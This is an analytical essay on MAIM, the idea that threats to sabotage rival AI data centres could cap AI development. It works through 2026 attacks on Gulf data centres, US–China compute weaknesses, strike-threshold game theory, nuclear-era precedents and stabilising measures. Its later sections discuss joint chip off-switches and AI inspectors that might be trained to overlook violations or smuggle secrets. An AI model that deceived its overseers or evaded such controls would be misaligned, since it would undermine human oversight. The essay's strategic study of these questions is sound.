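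The same attack therefore put buildings out of use for more than half a year but many of the services inside them for only a few days. How long an AI project would be down depends on whether it could move to another data centre as easily as the delivery app. Its models and code can move almost as easily, but the app needs only a little computing power, while a project that fills one of the world's largest data centres needs another of similar size. The chief executive of one of AWS's partners told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that American national security agencies have little slack for replacing lost capacity, particularly in wartime.

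An AI company has one reserve that a delivery company lacks, because it can move chips from paying customers to its researchers. This would be expensive, but a government that believed its survival depended on the project could order the move or pay for it.

The Gulf attacks also show that the attacker need not be a superpower. A much weaker country put an American company's data centres out of use for months while under heavy attack itself. One person quoted by Axios wondered who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out, though one small drone probably wouldn't destroy a whole campus. By September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates were considering underground data centres. Iraq and Iran also responded to attacks by making their nuclear programmes harder to find or reach.

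None of the reports mention frontier models being trained at the damaged sites. The reports are good evidence that states can disable data centres for a long time, but only indirect evidence of how this would affect AI progress.

### China and the United States have different weaknesses

The two main rivals would lose different amounts from the same kind of attack. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Horinger reached that size in August 2026. The world's largest site had about the same capacity in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest data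 centres.

Disabling Colossus 2 would therefore remove about 14 times as much computing power as disabling Horinger, so in that sense the United States has more to lose at any one site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Horinger accounts for about 3% of that, so sabotaging China's AI industry as a whole would require attacking many other sites. However, some of the total is computing power that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services, which a foreign host could cut off without an attack.

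The United States has better alternatives if it loses its largest site. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that Anthropic and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all had sites that held it. At that rate, an attack that left the United States with no site bigger than half the current record would set the size of its largest site back by roughly seven months. To set it back two years, rivals would have to disable every site with more than about 9% of the record capacity, because 2^(−24/7) is about 0.09. Disabling only the largest site would achieve very little if the next one was almost as big. These estimates cover only the size of single sites, and a developer that could spread its training over several would lose even less.

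China would find it harder than the United States to replace what it lost. Epoch AI's figures show that Horinger's buildings have taken about two years on average to go from the start of shell construction to full operation, and a similar building at Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. The buildings also need chips, and Huawei has trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory to use in 2026, though the gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028. American companies are short of chips too, but they get the best ones first, and a lack of money is unlikely to stop them from rebuilding. Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 34 times the estimated cost of Horinger.

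A strike on one site would do more immediate damage to the United States, but China would probably take longer to recover from a loss of the same size. Both would have some reason to fear sabotage, though not equally, and the ceiling on AI development only works if each fears it enough. The side that expects to recover faster might welcome an exchange of sabotage, as long as it stayed limited.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

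Even effective sabotage does not deter a target that believes its rivals will never use it. Wildeford and Delaney warn that fear of nuclear retaliation might hold those rivals back. The attacks on Iraq and Iran did not test this because neither country had nuclear weapons.

Doubts about whether sabotage works also make the threat less believable. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values stopping a rival's project at 100 and the expected harm from retaliation at 40. It would attack if sabotage had a 50% chance of success, for an expected benefit of 50, but not if the chance were 30%, for an expected benefit of 30. A target that can see this can escape the ceiling by making its project more resilient or by threatening worse retaliation. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney calls threats of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", and considers them plausible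 though destabilising.

Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to threatening a country's entire AI industry, but a weaker one if a recursion needs a very large data centre, because few sites would then be big enough. He also points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack may be able to prevent the attack, so a government that expects to win the race quickly has little reason to be afraid.

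Moving AI projects abroad may make the threat of sabotage more believable. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that these would put some of America's most important strategic assets in a volatile region. An attack there would still be very serious, but a rival might consider it more readily than an attack on Tennessee. But moving projects abroad would also invite attacks by countries with no interest in a ceiling on AI development.

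Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised a different objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, halting AI development has "essentially the same" consequences for a state as suffering a MAIM attack, since it loses its programme in both cases. The state therefore has more reason to race, which gives it at least some chance of escaping attack.

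This objection is correct if sabotage destroys only the forbidden project. It is less convincing if an attack would also destroy things the state could have kept by staying under the ceiling, such as the data centres that serve its ordinary customers. A variation on the earlier break-even formula shows the difference. Let *B* be the value of those ordinary facilities, *d* the share of them that an attack destroys, *V* the value of winning and *π* the chance that the project survives. Leaving aside the project's own cost and any further punishment, racing is better than holding back when

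*πV* > (1 − *π*)*dB*, or *V* > (1 − *π*)*dB* / *π*.

If the attack spares everything else, *d* is zero and any prize is worth racing for, as the RAND paper says. Suppose instead that *B* is 100, the project has a 30% chance of surviving, and an attack destroys half of the ordinary facilities. The state then races only if winning is worth more than about 117. If the chance of survival is 5%, winning must be worth more than 950.

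Precise sabotage is therefore the safest to carry out but the least frightening. A threat to a country's wider AI industry is more frightening, but carrying it out is more likely to start a war.

### A ceiling or a drag

Repeated sabotage can cap an AI project's progress or only slow it, depending on how quickly the project recovers compared with how often its rivals can attack. Suppose a project needs 24 months of uninterrupted work to reach decisive capability, and rivals attack it once a year.

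| Work lost to each attack | Progress in a year | Time to decisive capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 months | About 26 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 32 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 4 years |
| 9 months | 3 months | 8 years |
| 12 months | None | Never |

Attacks alone could maintain a ceiling only in the bottom row. In the other rows the state eventually reaches its goal, and the attacks have to continue until then. The numbers are invented, but the real cases suggest a wide range. The customers who left the Gulf quickly would be in the top row, while the data centre in Bahrain would be in the bottom one, because AWS still could not restore it after more than six months. A frontier AI project with plenty of chips elsewhere would be nearer the top, and one that depended on a single site, or could not buy replacements, would be nearer the bottom.

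A ceiling that depends on fear requires less than this. Leaders might give up if they expected the project to take eight years, with an attack every year. But a government that expected to lose three months a year would probably carry on, particularly if its rival was losing three months as well. Abecassis describes tabletop exercises in which both sides continued under constant sabotage. Losing three months a year would add eight months to the 24-month race in the table, and alignment research would gain less than eight months of work if it lost computing power in the same attacks.

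Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage threats would be useful even if they only slowed a project. A determined racer would have to spend resources on protection, and threats aimed specifically at an intelligence recursion would give it a reason to prefer less risky methods.

This is a good defence of MAIM as a policy, because a slower and more cautious race is better than a fast and reckless one, but it doesn't show that sabotage threats would put a ceiling on AI development. If protection took a fifth of a project's resources and research slowed in proportion, 12 months of work would take 15. The extra three months could help alignment researchers if they kept their own share of the resources. But the state would also end up with a better-protected project, which would weaken later threats against it. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggests that rivals could threaten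 to sabotage any attempt to build a large underground data centre. They would then have to be willing to attack a building site before it held any dangerous AI.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US AI ecosystem more resilient in order to discourage conflict, and does not aim to restrict the pace of AI. Mazarr suggests dispersing, concealing and hardening parts of the ecosystem, and adding spare capacity. If such measures reduced the loss from each attack from nine months to one month, the project in the table would reach decisive capability in about 26 months instead of eight years.

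## How could the standoff turn into a preventive attack?

When a state makes its AI projects harder to sabotage, it is safer from small attacks, but its rivals may conclude that only a large attack will work. They would then be considering a preventive attack rather than a pre-emptive one, which aims to strike before an enemy attack that seems imminent. A state can have a motive for a preventive attack even if nobody is planning any aggression.

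### Why a promise isn't enough

The standard explanation comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason rational leaders may still fight. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep today's bargain once it has the power to demand a better one, and its rival knows this.

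In an invented example, two states share something worth 1 a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes everything that remains, and each side loses 1 from the fighting. Today the declining state has a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rising state. Both would prefer a permanent 60/40 split, which would give them 6 and 4.

But suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 10% after a year. The rising state could then get 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1 by fighting over the remaining nine years, so it won't accept less, which leaves at most 1.9 for its rival. Even if the rising state gives away the whole first year's share, the declining state ends up with 2.9 at best, so it does better by attacking now. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 55%, it could get as much as 6.95 by waiting, so it would have much less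 reason to fight. Robert Powell made the general point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones. An intelligence recursion could produce an extremely large and rapid shift.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) include preventive war among five catastrophic risks from AI, with a catastrophe defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They think such a war is particularly plausible if a state will not or cannot credibly promise in advance not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. It is hard to see how any government could make that promise credible, because even sincere leaders can't bind their successors, and after a recursion nobody else would be strong enough to hold the government to it.

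A ceiling on AI development is one way to avoid the commitment problem. If no state exceeds the ceiling, AI gives no state a sudden jump in power that rivals would want to prevent. The danger of a preventive attack returns when a state suspects that a rival is about to exceed the ceiling, or could do so faster than anyone could respond.

### The strike threshold

A simple rule shows how suspicion could lead to an attack. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to reach decisive capability, *s* the chance that a strike would stop it, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is better than waiting when

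*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*sL*).

Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 100, but attacking would itself bring a loss of 20. Attacking is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 20/(0.5 × 100), or 40%. A government that puts *p* at 30% expects a benefit of 15, which is less than the 20 it would lose. If one intelligence report then leads it to raise its estimate to 50%, the expected benefit rises to 25 and attacking becomes worthwhile.

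This is why the standoff could collapse abruptly, since suspicion can grow gradually but a government either attacks or doesn't. A government whose suspicion is at 39% might behave just like one at 5%, so its rivals might not notice how close it was to attacking, and several quiet years would be weak evidence that the next would be quiet too. Real leaders don't work from a formula, and most would want more than one report before starting a war, but they would still have to decide at some point that they had seen enough evidence to attack.

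The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers as well.

| Change from the first example | *s* | *L* | *C* | Threshold for attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100 | 20 | 40% |
| The strike is more likely to work | 80% | 100 | 20 | 25% |
| Losing the race would be less disastrous | 50% | 50 | 20 | 80% |
| Retaliation would be much worse | 50% | 100 | 60 | Never attacks |

The loss, *L*, is probably the most disputed of these. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives reasons to doubt that AGI could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to use its full cyber capabilities, and AGI would have no reliable way into systems that are physically cut off from outside networks. Leaders who found this convincing would need to be much surer of a breakthrough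 before they attacked. But a government that believes its rival is about to gain permanent control of the world will set *L* very high, even if it is wrong.

### Fear of going second, and the loss of quieter options

Each side may also worry that the other will attack first. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how this fear can reinforce itself, as each side becomes more likely to attack because it thinks the other is. Suppose *r* is the chance that the rival attacks if a government waits, and *D* is the extra damage the government suffers by going second. The government then attacks if *spL* + *rD* is greater than *C*. In the first example, *spL* was 5 less than *C* when *p* was 30%. If *D* is 50, any *r* above 10% is enough to make that government attack, and the rival can do the same calculation.

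The fear that a rival will attack first ought to be weaker for data centres than it was for nuclear missiles. If you destroy a rival's data centres, it still has the missiles to destroy yours, so attacking first doesn't protect you much. It would protect you more if the AI running in those data centres were itself a weapon, such as one that could disable your air defences or power grid. Each side therefore has more reason to attack first as armed forces come to depend more on AI.

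Better computer security creates a different problem. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the suggestion that cyberattacks on a rival's AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If so, a state can justify using them on fairly weak evidence. Suppose a covert cyberattack harms the attacker by 5 units and has a 30% chance of working, while a missile strike harms it by 50 and has a 70% chance. If a successful attack prevents a loss of 100 units, the threshold is about 17% for the cyberattack and 71% for the missiles.

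If the target's defences make the cyberattack useless, its rivals will wait longer before acting. The target then gets closer to decisive capability without interference, and the first attack it suffers is a missile strike, so the delay may look more stable than it is. Rivals that expect to lose their covert options may instead use them early, on poor evidence, while they still work.

Some states have little to lose from retaliatory sabotage. Russia, which Hendrycks and Khoja thought might turn to preventive war, has few large data centres to attack, and its nuclear arsenal would make others cautious about retaliating in other ways. It also has to worry about two countries leading in AI. If it thought the United States and China each had an independent 25% chance of being about to succeed, it would put the chance that at least one was at 44%. However, stopping only one might just let the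 other win. If each strike independently had a 50% chance of working, both would work only 25% of the time.

### What builds up under the ceiling

A long standoff may become more dangerous even if nobody cheats, because a ceiling on what AI can do doesn't stop companies from buying chips or finding better algorithms. Suppose that when the standoff begins, a state would need 24 months to break out from the ceiling to decisive capability. Each year after that, its stock of chips doubles and better algorithms double what each chip can do. The gain from algorithms is close to what Patel and Han's experiments imply for 2019 to 2025. If breakout time shrinks in proportion, it falls to six months after one year and six weeks after two.

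An earlier example assumed that rivals would need five months to detect a recursion and two more to agree on a response. On these numbers, they could no longer respond in time once the standoff had lasted about 11 months. The time available to them would actually shrink more slowly, since experiments and construction take time however many chips a state has. But each year a government would still have to trust its rivals more or be ready to attack on less evidence.

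This creates a dilemma for alignment research, because the AI systems doing it need the same chips. If states limited how many chips they accumulated, they would keep breakout times long but have less AI labour for alignment. Success in alignment could also be destabilising. A government that had held back partly because it feared losing control of its AI would have one less reason to wait, so rivals that heard about a breakthrough might conclude that the race was about to restart.

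A short breakout time could in principle help keep the peace. Michael Mazarr, the RAND researcher who doubts that threats of sabotage are credible, proposed something similar for nuclear weapons in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995). States would take their weapons apart but keep the ability to reassemble them, so each could rearm if a rival did. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Schelling was sceptical of such a world. He expected states to plan for rapid rearmament and for attacks on one another's nuclear facilities, so that every crisis would become a nuclear crisis. His objection seems stronger for AI, where starting recursive self-improvement a few weeks after a rival might be fatal.

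### Does MAIM have a stable equilibrium?

The day after the MAIM proposal appeared, one critic argued that it could never settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the critic's game, each state can develop AI moderately, race for superintelligence or attack. Because the payoff from superintelligence may be infinite, the critic reasoned, racing always beats moderate development, and attacking also becomes more attractive than cooperating.

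The trouble with this argument is that it treats the prize as infinite. Even a tiny chance of winning an infinite prize would justify any finite risk, so nuclear retaliation wouldn't deter anyone either. If the payoffs are finite, a theorem John Nash published in 1950 guarantees at least one equilibrium in any game with a finite number of players and options, although the players may have to choose at random and the outcome may be bad for everyone.

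The critic's worry is more convincing when the outcomes have finite values. Suppose a builder gets 100 if it races and wins, 30 if it holds back and is not attacked, and −10 if it races and an attack stops it, or if it holds back and is attacked anyway. If an attack on a racing project succeeds 80% of the time, racing under attack has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−10) = 12.

| The builder's payoff | The rival doesn't attack | The rival attacks |
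|---|---|---|
| The builder holds back | 30 | −10 |
| The builder races | 100 | 12 |

If the rival can't see what the builder is doing, the builder does better by racing whether or not the rival attacks. A rival that realizes this will attack if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the loss it expects from attacking. The only equilibrium is then for the builder to race and the rival to attack. But if the rival can see what the builder is doing and would attack only if it races, the builder gets 12 from racing and 30 from holding back, so it holds back.

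Real intelligence would be somewhere in between, which makes a peaceful equilibrium hard to maintain. If builders always held back, every alarm would be false, so sensible rivals would ignore alarms, and builders would then race. If the game is played only once, the equilibrium therefore includes some cheating and some attacks. Over many years, rivals might act on alarms to preserve their reputation, which would discourage cheating, but they would sometimes attack a state that had done nothing wrong. MAIM does have an equilibrium, contrary to the critic's claim, but the critic is right to doubt that it would always be peaceful.

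### Two attacks that never came

Before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to use its temporary advantage. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he called for an international authority to control atomic weapons and for pressure on the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. He thought the Soviet leaders would probably give way. He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had.

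Russell was trying to solve the commitment problem by force. A Soviet promise would have been unreliable, so he wanted an institution that would prevent a dangerous shift in power. His proposal resembles the suggestion that states could threaten sabotage to win inspections of one another's AI projects.

The American government never adopted a policy of preventive war. The United States had only about 13 atomic bombs in 1947, too few to be confident of defeating the Soviet Union, whose army might have overrun Western Europe in response. Many Americans would also have found an unprovoked attack repugnant, as NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy, acknowledged when it rejected the idea in 1950. By then it was too late to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1948, the CIA had thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949.

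The United States came closer to attacking China's nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the deliberations from declassified documents. President Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as a grave danger, and his military advisers drew up options that included sabotage and air attack. In July 1963, he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

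Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, argued against an attack. He expected a Chinese bomb to have a limited effect on the balance of power, because American nuclear forces would remain vastly superior. He also doubted that the United States had found all the important facilities, so even a successful strike might only buy time. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack alone. China tested one a month later. In late August, American analysts had judged that the test site was nearly ready, but that China would lack the material for a bomb until after the end of the year.

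American officials had little doubt that China would eventually get the bomb, but they did not attack because they thought they could live with it. In terms of the strike threshold, *p* was close to 100% and *L* was fairly small. If *L* is 30, *s* is 50% and *C* is 20, the benefit of attacking is 15 even when *p* is 100%, which is less than *C*. Leaders who believed that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence would not have this reason for restraint. More broadly, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) examined cases from 1941 to 2000 and found that states tended to attack nuclear programmes, or consider it, when they felt highly threatened by the country concerned.

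President Johnson's advisers qualified their decision by saying that they expected to look very closely at attacking China's nuclear facilities if the United States found itself fighting China for some other reason. Once a war has begun, an attacker already faces much of the harm that starting one would bring. If the harm from attacking in the first example fell from 20 to 5, the threshold would fall from 40% to 10%. A war over Taiwan could therefore end the AI standoff even if neither side had gone near the ceiling.

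### Planning for strikes on Chinese data centres

Some American strategists now discuss preventive attacks on AI projects in much the same way. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that pre-emptive war might become more tempting. He called talk of bombing data centres irresponsible and said it was taking hold in capitals around the world.

In August, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined the idea in more detail. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first. He also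 calls for better ways to track progress towards AGI and for diplomatic channels with China.

The Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), reported that Stokes's options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI. The strikes could come before China had finished developing it. He said at an online event that agencies such as the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

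The United States is ahead in AI, so the scenario depends on a surprise. Stokes thinks China could make a sudden breakthrough, perhaps in robotics or other AI that acts in the physical world. News of one could push a government's estimate over its threshold overnight. Deciding in advance what evidence would justify an attack might help, because officials could set a high standard while they were calm. But having a plan ready would also speed up an attack, leaving less time to find out that the news was wrong.

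Stokes himself warns that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. CNAS also says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that China's AI community doesn't focus on AGI the way Silicon Valley does. If CNAS is right, the United States would lose less from a Chinese win, and China is less likely to be about to win, so an attack is harder to justify. Stokes adds that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, so the United States might not know when to intervene.

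William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be "reckless in the extreme" to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future, and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. 观察者网 repeated the phrase in its headline. It accused Stokes of pushing technological competition towards open war, and said that such competition was no reason to fight. The site acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but said that openly discussing strikes would poison the atmosphere.

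Defenders of MAIM could reply that a threat deters only if rivals know about it, but Chinese leaders might well read this one as a threat to keep China behind. The proposed strikes would fall on a Chinese project that was catching up with American ones or overtaking them, and nothing in the proposal would hold American companies back. That reading would give Chinese leaders a reason to hide their best projects or prepare to attack first.

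### The ship that almost started a war

An incident that came to light in September 2026 shows how a false report could bring a government close to using force. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) summarises CNN's account. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the results into a report, which circulated within the military.

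American forces were preparing to board the ship, and their aircraft were already in the air, when a closer review exposed the mistake. CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". Feng's article appeared in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the facts come from CNN. A week later, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

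The incident shows that a confident report can start an operation before anyone has checked it properly, although it had nothing to do with sabotaging an AI project, and boarding one ship is a much smaller step than bombing a data centre. The reviewers caught the error because they still had time. If governments believed a rival could break out in six weeks, they would feel pressure to cut such reviews short and might also rely on AI to read the evidence faster.

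### Is the race to blame?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and not from MAIM, and they are right about the basic motive. Fearon's commitment problem requires only a large shift in power, and American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme without any theory of mutual sabotage. If MAIM didn't exist, a government that expected a rival to dominate the world would still think about stopping that rival.

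But MAIM also lowers the strike threshold. It requires states to leave their AI projects vulnerable so that threats of sabotage will work. This should make builders more cautious and so reduce *p*, but it also makes a strike more likely to succeed. In the earlier table, raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% lowered the threshold from 40% to 25%. If rivals put *p* at 45% in an open race between well-protected projects, they would attack, and MAIM would prevent this if it reduced *p* to 20%. But if they put *p* at 35% in the open race, they would not attack, and MAIM would cause an attack if it reduced *p* only to 30%.

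The taboo that Delaney saw against striking a rival's civilian AI project also affects how willing governments are to attack. The attacks of March 2026, which Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes as unprecedented, may have weakened that taboo, although they took place during a war already under way. MAIM could weaken it further by making such attacks seem a normal way to keep the peace. The risk of attack would depend a good deal on whether governments adopted only MAIM's threats or also the clear warnings and limited responses that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

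MAIM would also change how long the danger lasts. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A successful ceiling would slow the race by prolonging the ambiguous period. Alignment researchers would get more time, but throughout that time governments would have to keep judging from incomplete evidence whether a rival was about to break through.

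## What could make the standoff safer, and what would that cost?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a standoff over AI to stay peaceful on its own. They suggest several measures that would make an attack less likely or less deadly. Most would require a state to give up some secrecy or protection, and by December 2026 the United States and China had not adopted any of them.

### An agreed escalation ladder

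When a government finds that someone has interfered with its leading AI project, its leaders have to guess whether the attacker intends to stop there or is starting a war. If both sides had already agreed on the order of responses, from espionage up to physical strikes, the leaders could recognise when an attack was limited.

Governments may find it difficult to agree on the order of the rungs. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample ladder classes stealing a model's weights as covert sabotage, one rung above espionage, but a government that steals models probably considers it espionage. It would be much better for governments to discover that disagreement in talks before a crisis.

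A rival can also use a ladder to work out which projects it can risk. If China said it would answer a small recursion only with cyberattacks, an American company could prepare for cyberattacks and go ahead. A ladder would also require both governments to admit that they plan to sabotage each other's companies. The closest thing to a ladder so far is the CNAS list of options for stopping a Chinese project. CNAS, an American think tank, wrote it without China, and it drew an angry response in the Chinese press.

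### Data centres far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest putting large AI data centres far from large populations, as the superpowers did with missile silos during the Cold War. Delaney would also keep them away from critical military and civilian infrastructure. An attack on a data centre would then kill fewer people, so the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate.

The drawback is that leaders would find it easier to order an attack that would kill fewer civilians. In the earlier strike-threshold example, attacking meant a loss of 20 for the attacker and was worthwhile once suspicion passed 40%. If a remote location reduced the expected retaliation enough to lower that loss to 15, the threshold would fall to 30%. Remote sites are probably still worth having, because the worst outcome is a strike that escalates into nuclear war, and mass civilian deaths would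 make that more likely.

Some data centres are already remote, but companies choose sites mainly for land and electricity. Colossus 2, the largest, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. Distance from a city helps less if the site shares the city's power supply, since an attack on the supply would hit both.

### Inspections

Inspections would give a state less reason to attack on a guess, because it could check whether a rival's data centre was building a dangerous model or just serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but it is not an encouraging example of inspection between hostile powers. President Eisenhower proposed the idea in 1955, and Soviet leaders rejected it as a way to spy. Countries signed the treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The United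 States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

Inspections inside an AI company could reveal far more than aerial photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might do the inspecting, examining code and commands on site and reporting only whether the project complied. They call this speculative but increasingly plausible. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI, and each would worry that the other had trained it to overlook things or to smuggle secrets out. The AI would also need to be reliably honest, which alignment researchers are still trying to achieve, though a fairly weak model with a narrow job might be good enough.

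Earlier arms control talks offer some guidance on how much inspection is enough. Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) begins with the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were at issue because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. No instrument could determine the right number of visits, so each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

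A hypothetical case shows why those numbers mattered. Suppose a state hides one forbidden AI project among 30 suspicious sites and inspectors pick sites at random. Three visits in a year have a 10% chance of finding it, and seven have a 23% chance. Over five years, with a new random selection each year, the chances rise to 41% and 73%. But a recursion might take only months, so inspectors would need many more visits or continuous records.

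Daley considers an agreement of that second kind. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint office would compare these with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each state only a warning of what the other was doing, and both could go on developing AI without a ceiling.

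Some of the technology is available. Daley notes that an agreement could compel data centre operators to hand over logs. A further step would be hardware that proves cryptographically how it has been used without revealing the training process. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, software updates could make existing chips report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to show which country a chip is in, but not what it is doing.

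Daley mainly argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets, while restricting access leaves doubt that domestic opponents of the deal can use to demand more. Better AI analysis catches more cheating, but it also lets the inspecting side infer more from the same records. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. The problem should be especially bad under MAIM, where the state asking to inspect a data centre is also threatening to disable it.

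A limit on training computation would also have gaps. Thousands of AI researchers could work without anyone starting a large training run, and better methods would weaken the limit every year.

States might not agree to even a perfect monitoring system. Daley assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last. But a leader that thinks it can win a permanent monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring, because advance warning would mainly help its rival. MAIM is meant for that situation, so states would most want inspections when the leader had the strongest reason to refuse them.

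### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues also list joint off-switches among the measures that could stabilise the standoff. One way to build them would be to adapt a feature they propose against smuggling, which makes chips stop working unless they regularly receive an electronic authorisation. If the largest data centres in both countries needed authorisation from both governments, either government could halt the most advanced projects on both sides without damaging anything.

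The main advantage is that a mistake would be reversible. Suppose a missed crossing does 100 units of harm and a false alarm only 2, because the data centres can restart a week later. By the earlier formula for false and missed alarms, a government should then act at a suspicion of about 2%. Acting that early is safer than waiting for near-certainty and sending missiles, but a government might stop its rival's research every few weeks because of a rumour. The two sides would probably have to limit how often they use the stops, and making each stop apply to both countries' projects would discourage frivolous use.

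A thief or a software fault could also trigger a switch that rivals can use, so states would hardly want one on chips that run banks and hospitals. Each side would be tempted to keep some chips without the switch, and finding those would require inspections. The two countries have no such arrangement.

### A promise not to harden data centres

The closest nuclear precedent for the measures meant to stabilise MAIM is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. It limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The reasoning was that a state with a good shield might dare to strike first, expecting to stop whatever missiles its enemy had left, so each side could reassure the other by staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want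 similar understandings that states will not fortify their AI projects, because even a rumour of fortification could lead a state to suspect that a rival was preparing a bid for dominance.

It was hard to persuade leaders to leave their own people undefended. When American officials raised the idea in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack was not. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came five years later and lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

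Each side checked the other's compliance mostly by satellite, which worked because missile defences need enormous radars that take years to build. American intelligence spotted a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty. Neither side had to go to war over it in the meantime, because a single radar did not threaten to end the nuclear balance in a few months.

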